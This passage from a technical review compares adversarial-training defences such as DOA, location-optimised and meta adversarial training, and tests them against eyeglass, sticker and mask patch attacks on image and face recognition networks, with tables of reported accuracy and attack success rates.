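| DOA, 100×50, exhaustive | 99.30% | 97.83% | 97.18% | 81.24% | 24.19% |
| DOA, 100×50, gradient | 99.53% | 96.75% | 87.42% | 57.48% | 24.62% |
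| DOA, 70×70, exhaustive | 99.41% | 97.29% | 96.53% | 63.23% | 44.14% |
| DOA, 70×70, gradient | 98.83% | 96.31% | 93.82% | 92.19% | 31.34% |

Patches the size of the training rectangle barely affect any of the DOA networks. Wu and colleagues describe DOA as highly robust even at a patch size of 20%, but error rates at that size range from 8% to 43% depending on the variant. The variants that do well follow no obvious pattern, since the gradient shortcut helps with the square but hurts with the oblong. Small chance differences in training or in the patch may explain much of the spread.

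With a 25% patch, more than half of the faces are misclassified under every variant. A patch that large also hides much of the face, so some of the errors may have little to do with its pattern. Accuracy declines more gradually on traffic signs. The best DOA network for signs classified 72.30% correctly under a 20% patch and 58.71% under a 25% patch, compared with 33.10% and 22.47% for the undefended network.

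### Why a rectangle helps against eyeglasses

Eyeglass frames are thin and run across the whole face, so no training rectangle has their outline. Like the rectangles, though, they change a small area by a large amount. They also cover fewer pixels (about 3,260, against 4,900 for the square). The position search often places the rectangles on the same part of the face as the frames. In the examples that Wu and colleagues print, the rectangles are on the eyes and the upper lip.

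A plausible explanation is that an ordinary network lets strong evidence from one small area decide its answer, so an attacker who controls that area can outweigh the evidence from the rest of the face. During DOA training, strong evidence from any single area is often false, so the network can lower its loss only by relying less on any one area and requiring support from several. If this is right, the object's total area should matter a lot and its exact shape very little.

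Wu and colleagues tried three other shapes: a group of triangles and a circle, a large triangle, and a heart that covers 8% of the face. DOA protected against all three and also helped against an attack on scattered individual pixels. The collapse between 15% and 25% is to be expected once the attacker controls more of the image than the training rectangle covered.

Unlike stickers, small changes across the whole image shift the evidence from every area at once, leaving no clean area to rely on. Even when each pixel value changed by at most 2 levels, the DOA networks identified only 33% to 41% of faces, slightly fewer than the undefended network's 44%. DOA therefore seems to make a network less dependent on any one region without making it less sensitive to faint patterns. This is an inference from accuracy figures, not from inspecting what the networks compute.

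Evidence from other image tasks counts against the simpler explanation that the network just adapts to partly covered faces.

### Optimising the position and the pattern together

In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) optimize the patch's position along with its pixels. After each PGD step, they test a 2-pixel shift of the patch and keep it if the loss rises. The full version tests all four directions and picks the one that raises the loss most, while a version that needs less computation tests one random direction. Half of each training batch consists of clean images.

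The researchers trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, which contains 43 classes of German traffic signs. The patch measures 8 by 8 pixels, 6.25% of the image, and may not touch the central 10 by 10 pixels, so it can't simply hide the object. To test each network, they attacked every image from 33 starting points, with 100 or 1,000 steps each, and counted the image as an error if any attempt succeeded. The table gives error rates with no patch and under the attack with full position search.

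| Patches used in training | CIFAR-10, no patch | CIFAR-10, attacked | GTSRB, no patch | GTSRB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 100.0% | 2.7% | 98.8% |
| Random colours | 9.1% | 99.9% | 2.0% | 79.9% |
| Adversarial, fixed position | 10.1% | 85.1% | 2.1% | 93.9% |
| Adversarial, random position | 9.1% | 63.3% | 2.1% | 16.4% |
| Adversarial, one-direction search | 8.7% | 62.8% | 2.4% | 10.4% |
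| Adversarial, full search | 8.8% | 45.1% | 2.7% | 10.6% |

Training on patches with random colours gave no protection on CIFAR-10 and only a little on GTSRB, even though these patches cover as much of the image as adversarial ones. The training patches therefore have to be adversarial, not just cover part of the object. Training with patches at one fixed position also failed once the attacker could choose another. None of these training methods reduced accuracy on clean images by more than half a percentage point.

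The remaining 45.1% on CIFAR-10 is much worse than DOA's residual rates on faces and stop signs, but Rao and colleagues used much stronger attacks. Their network trained on random positions and attacked at random positions had an error rate of 16.8% against a 50-step attack from three starting points, but 57.2% when the number of steps was raised to 1,000. The eyeglass attack on DOA ran for at most 300 steps. Rao and colleagues also note that DOA's patch test used universal patches (one pattern for many images), which are weaker than patches tailored to each image. The difference can be large. On their own fully trained network, universal patches aimed at one class produced an error rate of only 9.1%.

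Position search may matter less than the number of PGD steps used in training. When Rao and colleagues gave every training method the same budget of 50 forward passes per attack, random positions with 50 PGD steps produced a CIFAR-10 error rate of 35.7%. This was lower than the rate for the full position search with either 10 steps (56.5%) or 25 steps. On GTSRB, however, random positions did worse than the one-direction search, with an error rate of 20.0% compared with 10.4%.

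Li and Ji trained a second network to produce the position and pattern of each patch in a single pass. It trains in alternation with the recognition network, so each adapts to the other. On the ten-person face task, the resulting model identified 94.9% of photographs correctly after 300 steps of the eyeglass attack, an error rate of 5.1% compared with DOA's 14.1%. However, Li and Ji trained for 1,000 passes through the photographs, many more than DOA used, and they don't separate the effect of the extra training from that of the better attack.

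Their ImageNet results suggest that findings from ten faces may not generalise. With a patch covering 5% of the image, accuracy was 50.6% for DOA and 53.2% for their own method, compared with 0.1% without a defence. But both methods lowered accuracy on clean images from 76.6% to about 62%. The team trained on only ten images per category, which may account for some of this loss.

### One patch for many images

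A printed sticker has to work in many scenes, so a physical attacker needs something closer to a universal patch. Training against universal patches takes a lot of computation, because each patch must be optimised over many images and the best patch changes whenever the weights do. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, avoid starting from scratch each time by keeping a pool of 1,000 patches throughout training. For each image, the algorithm draws five patches from the pool and picks the one that causes the highest loss. It improves this patch with five gradient steps, trains the network on the result, and then moves the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the improved one. Each patch in the pool targets a particular wrong class, which keeps the pool diverse.

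Metzen and colleagues tested meta adversarial training on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 object categories, with patches that cover 14% of the image. The undefended network classified 55% of images correctly when they were clean and 2% under the strongest attack. With meta adversarial training, these figures rose to 59% and 53%. Metzen and colleagues attributed the gain in clean accuracy to less overfitting.

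Three older forms of adversarial training that also used patches ended at 6% to 9% accuracy. One of them, universal adversarial training, maintains a single patch. It kept 41% accuracy when the attacker started from random noise, but only 9% when the attacker started from a piece of a real image. The network had apparently learned to resist just the kind of patch that its own training produced. Ordinary adversarial training, with a new five-step patch for each image, ended at 6%. Training with adversarial patches evidently works only if the patches are strong and varied.

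The same team trained a traffic-light detector. A universal patch covering 0.45% of the image, placed away from the lights, reduced the undefended detector's mean average precision from 0.41 to 0.09. The best version of meta adversarial training kept the score at 0.38 under attack. Mean average precision falls when a detector misses objects or reports objects that aren't there, and most of the damage to the undefended detector came from false traffic lights rather than missed ones.

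### Detectors and signs since 2025

Recent work has mostly applied patch training to detectors, which have to find objects as well as classify them. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector on everyday photographs and tested how well it finds people. The method puts a square at a random place on each object, divides it into 64 smaller squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients. It also adds faint changes of at most 4 levels to the whole image. The table gives average precision, out of 100, under two attacks optimised against each detector: a printed patch and AdvTexture, a pattern that covers a person's whole outfit.

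| Training | Patch | AdvTexture |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 |
| Square patches and faint changes | 72.8 | 24.9 |
| Selected small squares and faint changes | 77.6 | 60.2 |

Without an attack, the full method scores 95.4 on the photographs used for the patch test, and the ordinary detector 96.2.

Training on square patches alone did not help here, which is hard to reconcile with DOA's success. The training attack may have been too weak. In the team's main setting, patches could change pixel values by at most 64 levels, a quarter of the full range, and their positions were random. The team also used a form of adversarial training that reuses gradients to save computation. Detection may also be a harder task. Training on larger patches does not fix the problem, because doubling the side of the square lowered the score against the printed patch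 from 78.3 to 63.4 in a related comparison. Li and colleagues suspect that large patches destroy too much of the object for the network to learn from.

A detector trained only on faint changes did surprisingly well, scoring 56.1 against the patch and 30.5 against AdvTexture, well above the ordinary detector. This is a better result than ℓ∞ training gave on faces, and it suggests that combining the two kinds of training is worth trying on faces too.

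Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, try to make the training patches more varied. They argue that the usual optimisation keeps finding similar patches, which leaves the trained detector vulnerable to patches at other positions and angles. Optimising each patch on a random subset of the images let them produce 25 patches in 113 hours, whereas the standard method took 49 hours to produce one. Their patches were slightly weaker, with an average success rate of 60.0%, compared with 66.9% for the standard method.

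*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) trains a classifier on traffic signs with two masks over them, then runs it inside PatchCleanser, a procedure that covers parts of each image with masks before deciding. PatchCleanser can guarantee for some images that no patch within the stated limits will change the answer. The training raised the share of GTSRB images that are both correctly classified and guaranteed from 4.8% to 60.0%. Accuracy under actual patch attacks was 85.7%. Training on plain occlusions failed for Rao and colleagues, but it works here, presumably because PatchCleanser's masks can cover the patch before the classifier sees the image.

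### Verifying people the network has never seen

DOA's face results come from a network that chooses among ten people it was trained on. *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations* (Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath, 2020) tested patch training on open-set verification, with 27 people who were not in the training data.

Their own method is meant to make training work with attacks that take little compute. Two photographs of different people usually also differ in pose and background, so a network can tell them apart without using much detail from the faces. The team used an image generator to produce pairs that show different people with the same pose, hair and background. They then trained on adversarial patches placed at random positions instead of searching for the best ones. Without the generated images, this kind of training failed.

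The table gives the area under the ROC curve for impersonation. This is the probability that two photographs of the same person lie closer together than an attacked pair showing different people, so guessing would score 0.5. The eyeglasses cover 2.6% of the image, the square patch 2.5% and the universal eye patch 10%.

| Training | No attack | Eyeglasses | Square patch | Eye patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
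| Generated pairs, no adversarial training | 0.977 | 0.590 | 0.695 | 0.657 |
| Real pairs, random positions | 0.886 | 0.704 | 0.700 | 0.571 |
| DOA, 10 candidate positions | 0.967 | 0.843 | 0.831 | 0.879 |
| Generated pairs, random positions | 0.978 | 0.868 | 0.850 | 0.893 |

DOA's protection clearly extends to strangers when the attacker attempts impersonation. Training on the generated pairs works slightly better and takes 11 hours instead of 25, not counting the 14 hours needed to train the generator.

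Both defenses did much worse against dodging. At a threshold with a 5% false positive rate, DOA detected only 19.8% of the attacks and the new method 25.2%. Arvinte and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's greater freedom, since a dodger doesn't have to resemble any particular person. On the ten-person task, DOA had stopped about 86% of dodging attempts with larger eyeglasses. The verification test used different people, much smaller images (64 by 64 pixels) and a different training loss, so the comparison can't show which change caused the drop. But it does show that a low attack success rate in closed-set identification doesn't guarantee a low one in verification.

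## The same defence tested on other accessories and other networks

Liang Tong and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, two of the three researchers who introduced DOA, later helped test it on new accessories and networks. The tests used FACESEC, a framework Tong and colleagues built to measure how well face recognition systems withstand different attackers. They suggest that DOA is much less general than its first results implied. It failed against face masks in most of the networks, including one that resisted eyeglass frames fairly well.

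### How FACESEC works

FACESEC describes every attack along four dimensions. The first is whether the attacker makes a faint digital change to the whole image or adds an object to the face. The others are how much the attacker knows about the system, whether they want to avoid recognition or impersonate someone, and whether they can compute a separate pattern for each photograph or must use one for several people.

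The team tested five networks: VGGFace (the design in the original DOA experiment), a public version of FaceNet, and three versions of ArcFace with 18, 50 and 101 layers. For closed-set identification, they gave each network a new final layer with 100 names and trained it on 150 photographs per person. They kept one photograph of each person for testing, so each photograph accounts for one percentage point in the results. The original DOA test had more photographs but only ten people.

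The attacker could use one of three simulated objects:

- **Eyeglass frames** of the kind used by Sharif and colleagues.
- **Stickers** on the forehead and both cheeks, which together cover about 20% of the image. The team chose these areas because they matter less for recognition than the area around the eyes.
- **A face mask** with a coarse grid of colours, because cloth can't reproduce detail at the level of single pixels. The attacker chooses 16 by 8 colours. The algorithm enlarges this grid to 160 by 80 pixels, splits it down the middle and tilts each half to fit the face. Before tilting, the grid covers just over a quarter of the image.

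Each attack could use any colours and ran for 200 steps. The attack success rate is one minus the accuracy under attack, so it includes photographs the network would have misclassified without the attack.

The mask attacker can adjust only 384 values, in a grid of 128 colours, while the sticker attacker can adjust about 30,000 when the stickers cover 20% of the image. Undefended networks were still no safer against masks. When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, dodging succeeded on 99% to 100% of photographs with masks, 94% to 100% with stickers and 98% to 100% with frames.

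### Results after DOA training

Tong and colleagues retrained all five closed-set networks with DOA and repeated the dodging attacks. They show the results in a bar chart and give numbers for only some of them, and several of those numbers are bounds. The table combines these numbers with the rates for the undefended networks.

| Network | Object | Undefended | After DOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | Frames | 99% | below 30% |
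| VGGFace | Stickers | 98% | below 30% |
| VGGFace | Mask | 100% | above 70% |
| FaceNet | Frames | 100% | above 24% |
| FaceNet | Stickers | 100% | above 24% |
| FaceNet | Mask | 100% | 24% |
| ArcFace18 | Mask | 100% | above 70% |
| ArcFace50 | Mask | 99% | above 70% |
| ArcFace101 | Mask | 99% | above 70% |

On VGGFace, DOA worked against the frames, as in the original experiment, and also against the larger stickers. But masks succeeded against VGGFace and all three ArcFace networks on most photographs. On FaceNet, by contrast, DOA cut the success rate of masks from 100% to 24%, but Tong and colleagues describe it as considerably less effective against frames and stickers.

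The difference between FaceNet and the others is too large for the small test set to explain. With 100 photographs, a measured rate of 24% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 17% to 33%, which is far below 70%. Chance variation in training is harder to rule out, because the team reports only one DOA version of each network. The DOA variants in the original patch test differed widely, so a second training run of FaceNet might have given a noticeably different result.

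Tong and colleagues don't report how accurately the retrained networks identify faces without an attack. If DOA made FaceNet misidentify, say, 8% of ordinary photographs, about a third of its 24% would not be caused by masks. DOA caused no measurable loss on the original ten-person task, but telling 100 people apart is harder. The DOA tests in FACESEC also cover only dodging, so they don't measure how well the retrained networks resist impersonation.

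### Why masks might get through

Size is the simplest explanation. The mask covers more than twice the area of the original DOA training rectangles, and in the patch test by Wu and colleagues, accuracy fell sharply when the patch grew from 20% to 25% of the image. This roughly matches the VGGFace results, where DOA holds against stickers that cover 20% and fails against a mask that covers about 25%. The comparison is inexact because the original test used one patch for many images, and Tong and colleagues don't state the size of their training rectangles. Size may well explain the failures on VGGFace and the three other networks where the defence failed, but it doesn't explain the results on FaceNet, which resisted the largest object best.

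The coarse pattern may also matter. During DOA training, PGD adjusts every pixel in the rectangle separately, which tends to produce fine, noisy patterns. A network could learn to discount this noise and still be misled by broad squares of colour, because its training included nothing like them. Coarse patterns aren't inherently stronger, since an attacker who controls every pixel of the mask could also choose a coarse grid. FACESEC can't separate the effect of coarseness from that of size, because its only coarse object is also its largest. Testing a mask with pixel-level detail and eyeglass frames with coarse squares would help separate them.

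Position is a third difference between the objects, and it might explain FaceNet's reversal. Where DOA's search puts the training rectangles depends on which parts of the face the network relies on. If FaceNet relies more on the lower half, more of its rectangles would have landed there, so it would have been trained more on mask-like objects and less on glasses-like ones. This is a guess. It would be easy to check by recording where the rectangles land on each network, but no one seems to have published such a record.

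Tong and colleagues conclude that the success of the defence depends heavily on the network's architecture. Their results do vary by network, but FaceNet and VGGFace also learned from different collections of photographs before the closed-set training, which could explain some of the difference. The three ArcFace networks make a cleaner comparison because they share their original training data and loss function and differ mainly in depth. Masks defeated all three, so extra layers alone don't seem to solve the problem.

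Tong and colleagues also report no test with a plain mask, so some of the errors may come from covering the nose and mouth rather than from the mask's colours. The physical trial in *Adversarial Mask* (2021) included such controls. Participants walked along a corridor past a network camera without a mask, with an ordinary blue mask, with a random pattern, and with masks showing the lower half of a man's or a woman's face. They also wore the adversarial pattern, printed once on paper and once on fabric. The system had reference images with a standard mask digitally added, so it could compare masked faces with masked references.

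The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) reports a trial with 30 people in which recognition accuracy fell from 74.83% to 5.72% with the paper mask and 4.61% with the fabric one. The attack therefore still works after printing and during movement. But the target was an undefended ArcFace network, so the trial can't show how a DOA network would perform against a real mask. A test of that would benefit from the same controls.

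Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving such objects out. *RobFR* (2020), a large benchmark for face recognition, mainly tests small changes to the whole image, on the grounds that a patch's effect varies too much with its position, shape and scale for a fair general comparison to be easy. FACESEC's results support the claim that patch effects vary in this way. But an attacker can choose the object that works best, so a test of a defence against physical attacks needs to include several objects and report the results for each separately.

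### A retest on ArcFace

In *Embodied Active Defense*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared DOA with their own defence, in which the camera moves to view a face from several angles. They are a different team from the one that introduced DOA. They trained a 50-layer ArcFace network with DOA and tested open-set verification on 100 pairs of faces reconstructed in three dimensions from celebrity photographs. The attackers had full access to the network and used simulated eyeglasses covering 8% of the image.

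| Attack | Dodging, undefended | Dodging, DOA | Impersonation, undefended | Impersonation, DOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | 100% | 75.3% | 100% | 95.5% |
| EOT | 100% | 67.4% | 100% | 89.9% |
| GenAP | 99% | 87.6% | 99% | 96.6% |
| Face3DAdv | 98% | 95.5% | 89% | 89.9% |

DOA barely helped against impersonation, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered pairs from 88.86% to 79.55%. These results look much worse than those from the earlier verification test by Arvinte and colleagues, in which DOA clearly made impersonation harder.

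The training was probably too weak. Wu, Yang and colleagues describe ten PGD steps of 2 levels each, so no colour value in a training rectangle could move more than 20 levels. The original DOA used 30 steps of 8 levels or 50 steps of 4, enough to reach any colour. Wu, Yang and colleagues also state in an appendix that they kept the original default settings except for the patch size, which is hard to reconcile with the ten short steps. If they did use those steps, the retest shows that a weak version of DOA does not protect ArcFace, and a full-strength version might do better. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025), a follow-up, repeats the same DOA figures, so it doesn't resolve whether the training was too weak.

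The dodging results give some support to the idea that the pattern's texture matters. MIM and EOT adjust individual pixels, much as DOA training does, while GenAP and Face3DAdv search among patterns that an image generator can produce. All four worked almost every time on the undefended network, but after DOA the two generator-based attacks succeeded more often than the two pixel-based ones. Face3DAdv also optimises its pattern over many viewing angles, so texture may not be the only reason for its success. The impersonation results show no clear difference between the two types of attack.

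In their 2024 survey, Wang and colleagues still call it uncertain whether defences built into the model, including DOA, generalise to unknown attacks. FACESEC's results for masks are more discouraging, at least for networks trained only with rectangles. FACESEC does not test the obvious next step of adding masks to the training.

### Undefended networks and what the attacker knows

The remaining FACESEC results come from undefended networks, and DOA might change them in either direction. They are still useful for judging how hard each attack is to carry out.

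Without full knowledge of the target, the attacker has to train a substitute network and use a transfer attack. Tong and colleagues compared four levels of knowledge:

1. With no knowledge, the attacker uses different photographs of the same 100 people and combines the four architectures that the target does not use.
2. With the training set known, the attacker uses the target's own training photographs but still has to combine the other four architectures.
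3. With the architecture known, the attacker builds a substitute of the same design and trains it on different photographs.
4. With full knowledge, the attacker optimises the pattern on the target itself.

Against FaceNet, stickers succeeded on 1% of photographs when the attacker knew nothing about the network, 1% when the attacker knew the training set, 92% when the attacker knew the architecture and 100% when the attacker had full knowledge. The table gives dodging success rates on all five closed-set networks for attackers with no knowledge and for those who knew only the architecture.

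| Network | Frames, none | Frames, architecture | Stickers, none | Stickers, architecture | Mask, none | Mask, architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 23% | 70% | 5% | 47% | 26% | 63% |
| FaceNet | 13% | 90% | 1% | 92% | 30% | 83% |
| ArcFace18 | 6% | 44% | 1% | 37% | 27% | 71% |
| ArcFace50 | 9% | 44% | 0% | 14% | 29% | 67% |
| ArcFace101 | 3% | 26% | 4% | 8% | 26% | 54% |

Knowing the architecture helped much more than knowing the training photographs, which never raised any object's success rate by more than 12 percentage points. But "architecture" may understate what the attacker had. The team started each closed-set network from a public, pretrained one. If the substitutes started from the same public weights, as the description suggests, an attacker who knew the architecture also had a close copy of much of the target.

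An open-set comparison supports this suspicion. Tong and colleagues trained a second FaceNet on different photographs, and stickers transferred poorly between the two versions even though the architecture was the same. Faint digital changes transferred 94% of the time, so a shared architecture is enough for some attacks. The 92% for stickers is probably due largely to shared weights. Many real systems build on public networks, so the risk is realistic even if stickers transfer well only between networks with shared weights.

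Stronger attacks may exceed the low success rates recorded without knowledge of the target network. Optimising against four networks at once and adding momentum to the search raised the success rate of masks by up to 16 percentage points but hardly changed the results for stickers. Tong and colleagues call making pixel-level objects transfer better between networks an open problem, which a later method could solve. Verification (open-set) networks were also easier to attack. Without knowledge of the target, frames succeeded against 79% of photographs on open-set VGGFace and 54% on open-set FaceNet, compared with 23% and 13% on the closed-set versions.

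Impersonation was much harder without the network's weights. The attacker had to pass as the next person on the list instead of choosing a convenient victim. With no knowledge of the network, none of the three objects succeeded on more than 2% of photographs. Knowing the architecture raised the success rate to between 21% and 28% on FaceNet, but to at most 5% on the other networks. With full knowledge, the rates ranged from 50% (stickers on ArcFace101) to 100%.

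### One pattern for several faces

Tong and colleagues also designed single patterns for groups of people to share. At each step, their algorithm finds the face in the group that the pattern affects least and changes the pattern to raise the loss on that face. The attacker has full knowledge of the undefended network. The table gives dodging success in closed-set identification when 5 or 20 faces share a pattern.

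| Network | Frames, 5 | Frames, 20 | Stickers, 5 | Stickers, 20 | Mask, 5 | Mask, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 91% | 23% | 66% | 9% | 100% | 56% |
| FaceNet | 100% | 62% | 100% | 61% | 100% | 91% |
| ArcFace18 | 96% | 8% | 56% | 0% | 92% | 67% |
| ArcFace50 | 81% | 7% | 28% | 0% | 98% | 72% |
| ArcFace101 | 71% | 2% | 15% | 0% | 92% | 67% |

When 20 people share a single accessory, frames and stickers lose most of their effect on four of the networks, but a mask still works for more than half of the group on every network. The mask results for ArcFace18 and ArcFace101 are identical at every group size, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

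These figures matter most for an attacker who wants to give many people the same printed mask. A single attacker needs a pattern that works on many photographs of their own face, as in the trial by Sharif and colleagues. FACESEC doesn't measure this because it has only one test photograph per person. A pattern that fails for 20 people might still work reliably for one of them.

Shared patterns worked far better against open-set verification. With 20 faces per pattern, frames succeeded 65% of the time on ArcFace101, stickers 97% and masks 100%. (The 0% listed for stickers on ArcFace50 is almost certainly a misprint, because the rate is 100% for groups of ten.) Part of the gap between the two tasks probably comes from the threshold, which Tong and colleagues set for a false accept rate of 0.001. A threshold that strict makes dodging easier.

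## Face verification models that resist attack but reject many genuine users

A verification system can keep impersonators out by requiring a closer match, but it then rejects more genuine users. A low attack success rate (ASR) may therefore be due as much to a strict threshold as to a robust network. Four adversarially trained networks from the RobFR benchmark show how large this effect can be.

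### PGD training and TRADES on faces

Verification concerns people the network has never seen, but training still needs names. Developers train the network to classify a fixed list of people, then remove the final layer and keep the feature vectors. Under the ArcFace loss, the final layer holds one reference vector for each person on the list. If $\theta_j$ is the angle between a photograph's feature vector and the reference vector of person $j$, the loss for a photograph of person $y$ is

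$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

where $m$ is the extra angular margin and $s$ a scaling factor. CosFace, a similar loss, subtracts the margin from the cosine instead of adding it to the angle.

PGD training changes each photograph slightly to raise this loss, then updates the network to lower the loss on the changed photograph. TRADES, a later form of adversarial training, keeps the unaltered photograph in the objective:

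$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(x,y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the training names. The KL divergence measures how much two such lists differ and is zero when they are identical. The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary photographs, while the second penalises any change in the answers when an attacker alters the photograph. A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to stability and usually lowers accuracy.

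Both objectives concern the identities in the training set, but an attacker on a verification system works with pairs of photographs. Neither objective directly controls the cosine similarity of two strangers' vectors (the cosine of the angle between them), even though this similarity determines where an operator must set the threshold.

RobFR tests dodging and impersonation, with and without access to the network's weights. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, cite it as evidence that adversarial training protects face networks against small digital changes. But *PROVES* (2021), which uses face features to check where an image came from, reports that adversarial training raised its network's false positive rate from 0.1% to 7%. The training made the network more robust to attackers who had its weights but somewhat less robust to those who didn't.

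### Low attack success at a strict threshold

Kim and colleagues retested four of RobFR's trained networks. All have 50 layers and were trained on CASIA-WebFace, a public collection of face photographs. Two used PGD training and two used TRADES, with one network in each pair using the ArcFace loss and the other CosFace. The team also tested a certified network, which has a mathematical guarantee against small changes. Four of the five researchers had helped build it.

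The test photographs come from LFW, a standard collection whose usual test has 3,000 genuine and 3,000 impostor pairs. The researchers set each network's threshold to give a false accept rate (FAR) of 0.1%, then tried two kinds of impersonation.

The ZOO attack starts from a photograph of somebody else and changes its pixels. It has no access to the model's weights, so it estimates the gradient from the similarity scores the system returns. With 20,000 rounds of 128 pixel values each, and two queries per value as in the standard version, one attack needs about five million queries.

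The second attack generates a new face. The attacker has 100 synthetic faces that share an attribute, such as being male, and asks the system how similar each one is to the victim's photograph. An image generator uses these scores to produce a face that has the attribute but should still match the victim. In the transfer version, the attacker uses only their own network and sends no queries. The attack succeeds only if the generated face both matches the victim and has the chosen attribute.

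The table gives results at a FAR of 0.1%. The ranges cover five versions of the generated-face attack, which produced male, female, White, Black and Asian faces.

| Network | Threshold | TAR | ZOO | Generated faces, queries | Generated faces, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ArcFace | 0.590 | 38.88% | 2.27% | 0% | 0.46–3.95% |
| PGD, CosFace | 0.484 | 28.47% | 1.60% | 0% | 0.15–1.19% |
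| TRADES, ArcFace | 0.918 | 12.84% | 1.67% | 0% | 0.88–12.20% |
| TRADES, CosFace | 0.768 | 51.90% | 3.73% | 0% | 0.43–2.18% |
| Certified | 0.231 | 83.97% | 25.53% | 75.65–91.18% | 11.60–39.34% |

None of the four adversarially trained networks would be usable at this threshold, although they resist attack very well. ZOO succeeds less than 4% of the time, even with changes that Kim and colleagues note far exceed the usual bounds for adversarial examples.

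The TRADES network with the ArcFace loss has a true accept rate (TAR) of 12.84%, so it accepts about 385 of 3,000 genuine pairs and rejects the other 87% or so with no attacker involved. An impersonator who presented a second real photograph of the victim would be rejected just as often. The network's ASR of 1.67% is therefore much less reassuring than the same ASR would be for a network that accepts nearly all its users.

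In the transfer attack, white generated faces passed as the victim 12.20% of the time on this network, almost as often as another real photograph of the victim would. This comparison slightly favors the attacker, because the system compares each generated face with the same photograph the attacker used to make it, while a genuine pair consists of two different photographs.

Low impersonation success also doesn't show whether these networks resist dodging, which Kim and colleagues did not test. If a camera used the TRADES network with ArcFace to look for people on a watchlist, it would fail to match them in about 87% of comparisons with their photographs, even if they did nothing to avoid a match.

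The exact TARs are probably unstable. With 3,000 impostor pairs, a FAR of 0.1% corresponds to three pairs, so a few pairs of strangers who look unusually alike can move the threshold considerably. This is unlikely to explain a TAR as low as 12.84%, but small differences between the networks may not mean much.

### Relaxing the threshold

Kim and colleagues repeated the transfer attack, setting each threshold to maximize overall accuracy on LFW. The accuracy column below follows from their TAR and FAR, assuming equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs.

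| Network | Threshold | Accuracy | TAR | FAR | Generated faces, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ArcFace | 0.357 | 88.5% | 84.23% | 7.23% | 9.26–39.65% |
| PGD, CosFace | 0.260 | 87.2% | 84.03% | 9.67% | 6.91–22.36% |
| TRADES, ArcFace | 0.785 | 71.5% | 59.53% | 16.63% | 47.10–82.55% |
| TRADES, CosFace | 0.678 | 89.9% | 88.46% | 8.67% | 4.14–19.66% |
| Certified | 0.165 | 95.8% | 94.80% | 3.2% | 31.71–67.31% |

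Ordinary face networks get more than 99% of LFW pairs right, so all four adversarially trained networks are poor verifiers even at their best thresholds. The low success rate of attacks on them also depended heavily on the strict setting. When the setting was loosened, the success rate with White generated faces on the PGD network with ArcFace rose from 3.95% to 39.65%.

A fairer comparison uses thresholds at which the networks accept similar shares of genuine pairs. In the two tables, the certified network at the strict threshold and both PGD networks at the relaxed one have a TAR of about 84%. Averaged over the five types of generated face, the transfer attack then succeeds 19.3% of the time on the certified network, 20.0% on the PGD network with ArcFace and 11.5% on the one with CosFace. At a FAR of 0.1%, the two PGD networks had averaged only 1.4% and 0.6%. For this attack, most of their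 apparent advantage over the certified network came from rejecting more genuine users.

The relaxed threshold also lets in many strangers who attempt no attack. The TRADES network with CosFace accepts 8.67% of impostor pairs (the FAR), but only 6.61% of male, 5.32% of female and 4.14% of Asian generated faces (the ASR). On these three groups, the attack did no better than presenting a random other person's photograph, so it can hardly count as successful. The comparison is rough, because the generated faces differ from the victim in gender or race by design, while many of LFW's impostor pairs match in both.

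The same problem affects other attack papers. *Adv-Attribute* (2022) alters facial attributes with an image generator and computes the changes on two other face networks. It reports success rates of 60.80% against a PGD-trained network at a threshold of 0.233 and 33.50% against a TRADES network at a threshold of 0.637. Both thresholds are lower than any Kim and colleagues used for the corresponding type of training. If the networks are comparable, the looser thresholds may account for much of the difference between the two papers' results.

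### Testing the threshold explanation

The generated faces sometimes succeeded against the four adversarially trained networks when the attacker could not query them, but never when the attacker could. This is odd, because query access should normally help an attacker. It did help against the certified network, where success rose from 12–39% without queries to 76–91% with them.

Kim and colleagues think the thresholds may explain this. The certified network's threshold of 0.231 is close to that of ordinary networks, which suggests that its similarity scores are distributed much like those of the attacker's own network. The adversarially trained networks have far higher thresholds, so their scores are probably distributed very differently. The attack queries the target and uses its scores to decide how to combine faces on the attacker's network. If the same score means something different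 on each network, the target's scores are a poor guide. The attack's better results without queries support this explanation.

It explains the zeros well, but not the low transfer rates, since the transfer attack doesn't use the target's scores. Those rates seem to depend more directly on how strict the threshold is. The cleanest evidence comes from a comparison in which only the threshold differs. Kim and colleagues attacked Amazon's commercial face comparison service with 100 queried faces. One version of the attack succeeded 93.87% of the time at the default confidence threshold of 0.8, but 13.70% of the time at 0.99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement.

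Across networks, however, a higher threshold does not reliably mean a lower ASR. TRADES with ArcFace has the highest threshold of the five, 0.918, but its transfer rates are mostly worse than those of the other three adversarially trained networks. A cosine similarity of 0.918 corresponds to an angle of 23°, compared with 77° for the certified network's threshold. Since both thresholds give a FAR of 0.1%, the TRADES network must place some strangers' vectors very close together. Adversarial training has plausibly crowded the faces into a small part of the feature space, where genuine pairs no longer stand out. The high threshold would then result from this poor separation and would not itself protect against attacks.

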